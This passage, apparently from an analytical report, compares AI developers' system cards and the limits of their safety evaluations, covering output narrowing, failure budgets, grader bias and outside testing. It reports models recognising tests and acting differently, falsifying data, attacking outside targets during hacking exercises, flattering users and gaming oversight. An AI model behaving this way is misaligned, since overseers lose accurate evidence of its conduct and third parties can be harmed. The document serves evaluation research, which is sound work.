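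The reasoning setting used in testing also matters. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and its capability tests at the highest. Many of Astra's alignment results come from the highest setting, so they may reflect an uncommon kind of use.

Anthropic's political test shows how much the interface can matter. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with both requests in a pair being for the same thing but from opposing political sides. The table gives the share of answers that acknowledged other points of view.

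| Interface | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interface, no added instructions | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| Claude.ai, with Anthropic's instructions | 52.9% | 60.2% |

The newer model did this less often through one interface and more often through the other. A company that published the result for only one interface could therefore report that the model had got either better or worse.

This is the closest measure to output variety in the two summaries, but it counts the views within an answer, not the differences between answers. The same test gives a score for even-handedness, which rose from 86.2% to 97.9% on the developer interface. This score can't rule out homogenising, because an assistant that gave both sides the same stock answer could get a perfect score.

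Anthropic makes its cards easier to compare by keeping their structure similar. According to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the newest card covers the safety of AI agents in chapter 5 and prompt injection in section 5.2, as the Haiku 5.5 card does.

### One model, one deployment, many systems

Measurements of one model before release can show homogenising within that model and loss of monitorability. Measurements of one deployment over time can show steering, which develops during use. Shared errors become visible only in measurements of many systems across society.

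The measurements published in these documents concentrate on single models before release, partly because companies write system cards to support release decisions. Some tests that seem to cover deployment or society don't really do so.

OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks uses records of its own employees' work. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had the new model, Astra, write only the final turn. This shows how Astra would respond to those conversations. But because nobody reacts to Astra's answers, the simulation can't show whether employees would start to ask for different things, trust Astra more or check its work less.

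OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by having a simulated user hold a long conversation with the model and counting the share of replies that comply with the company's policies. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests have a similar limit, because a real person could still become more reliant on an assistant whose replies all comply.

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations comes closest to a public record of a deployment over time. It found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common over about a year. Independent researchers have also tracked live models hourly or daily, but they could see only the models' answers to their own questions.

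OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic for misbehaviour, so it could probably add to this record with little effort by publishing the monthly rate of flags and the version of the monitor used. This would help track drift in one kind of behaviour, but it wouldn't measure the variety of answers or changes in users.

Anthropic comes closest to measuring many systems when it compares its own and other developers' models on the same prompt-injection benchmark. But a success rate for each model doesn't show whether the models share weaknesses. If attackers succeed against each of two models in 10% of scenarios, both models fail in about 1% of scenarios when the failures are independent and in 10% when the models have the same weakness, yet the published rates are identical. Publishing the result for each scenario would distinguish the two cases, although it might also help attackers.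 The studies of correlated errors were possible because two public leaderboards had released every model's individual answers.

Success rates from different companies' documents are harder to compare. On Gray Swan's benchmarks, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 1.0% against Claude Opus 5.5. But OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without its extra protections, and the two sets of attacks may differ.

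### Why scores for single answers miss narrowing

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj uses the title phrase for a failure that leaves every measurement in use within its normal range. One example is *mode collapse*, in which training with rewards leads a model to settle on a small set of high-scoring answers. The reward goes up, and each answer looks good to a grader who sees it alone. The loss of variety appears only when someone compares the answers.

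The reason is mathematical. If p(y) is the share of answers of type y and s(y) is their score, the average score is

Σ p(y) × s(y).

Suppose every answer about the railway scores 9 out of 10, whether it focuses on cost, travel time or the village. The average is 9 if 50% of answers focus on cost, 49% on travel time and 1% on the village, and it is still 9 if they all focus on cost. The list of individual scores would also be the same in both cases.

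The mean pairwise distance does change. If d(y, y′) is the distance between two types of answer, it is

Σ p(y) × p(y′) × d(y, y′),

added up over all pairs of types. If different types have a distance of 1, this falls from 0.51 to 0 when all the answers switch to cost.

Scores for single answers can still reveal narrowing if the favoured style suits some questions badly, because scores for those questions fall. They can also reveal it if the grader rewards range within an answer, as Anthropic does when it checks for other points of view. Bajaj's argument therefore applies most strongly to questions with several equally good answers, where graders who see one answer at a time will miss the narrowing.

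Current evaluations omit a known measurement that would catch mode collapse, the variety of a model's outputs. Anyone who can sample the model can measure this. Bajaj notes that an AI judge can also partly detect a loss of variety if asked to assess it.

The paper's incident data add less support. The systems meant to catch the 36 public incidents missed 53% of them, but failures of evaluation, one of Bajaj's six categories, count as missed by definition. Another 14 incidents are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company cases. Bajaj discloses that the person who independently checked the labels also wrote the study behind the paper's best example of falling variety. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on any of these incidents.

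Cost is a weak reason for not measuring variety, because developers already sample models repeatedly for other purposes. For instance, Anthropic ran each of 122 hacking-related requests ten times on Haiku 5.5. Sampling 16 answers to each of the 2,700 requests in its political test would produce 43,200 answers. OpenAI's coding simulation produced more than twice that many responses, many of which involved using tools.

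### Thresholds for action

A published test result has more effect if someone has said in advance what will happen if it worsens. OpenAI and Anthropic have frameworks that tie certain test results to stronger safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tightened its security when Astra reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 applies thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and examines the model's ability to do AI research.

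Anthropic also tested how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a covert influence campaign. This test measures the model's potential for deliberate misuse, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary assistant steers its users.

Of the indicators for the four trajectories, monitorability comes closest to having a threshold. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't yet tell whether a future model has passed it.

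Bajaj proposes numerical limits, called *failure budgets*, that draw on existing regulation. The strictest allows one weighted failure per 1,000 requests, with a critical failure counting three times and a serious one twice. This limit applies to uses such as credit decisions and medical triage, which Bajaj matches to the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. The limit is five for customer-service assistants and 20 for internal office tools. These figures are Bajaj's own calibration and do not come from the Act.

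Bajaj's worked example contains an error. A credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one serious failure, for a weighted total of 5. By Bajaj's formula, that is 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of the allowed budget, but the paper reports 50%, with a warning.

A more basic problem is that a failure budget counts bad requests. If the news assistant answers every railway question well but always in the same way, it uses none of its budget. Bajaj's remedy therefore has the blind spot that the paper describes. A limit on narrowing has to apply to a sample of answers. For example, the developer could agree to investigate if the effective number of correct answers to a fixed set of questions falls 20% below last year's.

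### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in OpenAI's card, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that such low rates are not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had limited time for testing.

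Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looks for awareness that a model doesn't put into words. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. The forum post by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of audit transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10:

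| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

On a literal reading, awareness affected a choice in these cases. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

Without an estimate of how often a model recognises tests, evaluators can mistake rising test awareness for improvement. Suppose a model flatters users in 4% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 32% of tests, evaluators will find flattery in 2.7% of them. If the next version recognises 43%, that figure will drop to 2.3%, even though real users get as much flattery as before.

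In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol. A rough check on whether this awareness explains the gap is to look only at cases where neither model's reasoning showed it. Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags in those cases, so awareness shown in the reasoning doesn't explain its advantage, though awareness that doesn't appear there still could.

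OpenAI also tested whether the simulation looks real by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It picked the Astra simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this test more informative than the rates of voiced awareness.

Awareness was rare in the original work records, at 0.76%. Measuring real use should therefore avoid much of the problem, but it requires access to what people write.

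### Privacy, cost and graders

To limit the exposure of private data, OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations without identifying details and uses its own employees' tasks for the coding simulation. But employees aren't typical users, and OpenAI says the simulation is a better guide to risks inside the company than outside it. OpenAI also can't use the conversations to track how a person changes over six months, because it can't link them to individuals.

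A test of steering has to follow people, but its results can be published without identifying them. For example, the developer of the news assistant could publish only the averages for its two groups of 1,600 readers. Privacy is a more serious obstacle for an outside auditor, who would need individual records to check how the developer calculated those averages.

OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's external tool use takes significant computing power. A randomised trial of readers takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

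Companies also have to decide which models to test most thoroughly. Anthropic used only automated tests to measure Haiku 5.5's biological abilities because it isn't one of the most capable models. That is reasonable for weapons, where the most capable model is the most dangerous, but the number of users matters more for homogenising and steering. Haiku 5.5 is a small model built for high-volume work such as summaries, so a narrow style could spread further through it than through a more capable model that fewer people use.

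The graders are often related to the models they grade. A Claude model scores Claude's even-handedness. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor when it compared that model's monitorability with Astra's, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check both models' reasoning for signs that they were gaming oversight. Kim and colleagues found that such graders can be too generous. GPT-5.6 Sol may also interpret its own reasoning more easily than Astra's, which would exaggerate the decline in monitorability. Repeating part of the test with another company's monitor would show how large this effect is, and a human-labelled sample would help reveal errors that all the AI graders share.

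### What outsiders can measure

Developers choose which of their own tests to run and publish. Outsiders can check some indicators without permission, but others require the developer's cooperation.

| Measurement | Access an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Variety of answers, shared errors, drift in answers | Ordinary use of the model |
| Accuracy on rare cases | Ordinary use, and records that no model wrote |
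| Monitorability | The model's full written reasoning |
| Share of synthetic training data | The developer's training records |
| Effects on users | Volunteers or users whom the operator assigns at random |

The companies give some outsiders early access. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security. For Astra, the UK institute simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI published these results in the same card where it describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, so outside testing can add unfavourable evidence to a company's own account.

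Early access has limits. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on only two. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. Three days is too short to observe drift or a change in users.

Outsiders could measure more with repeated access. An evaluator could ask the live model the same questions every month and run monitorability tests on a fixed sample of its reasoning. Measuring effects on users would still require a comparison group. For browser-based services, researchers can sometimes create one themselves by recruiting volunteers and changing what they see, as the team behind the Firefox extension did.
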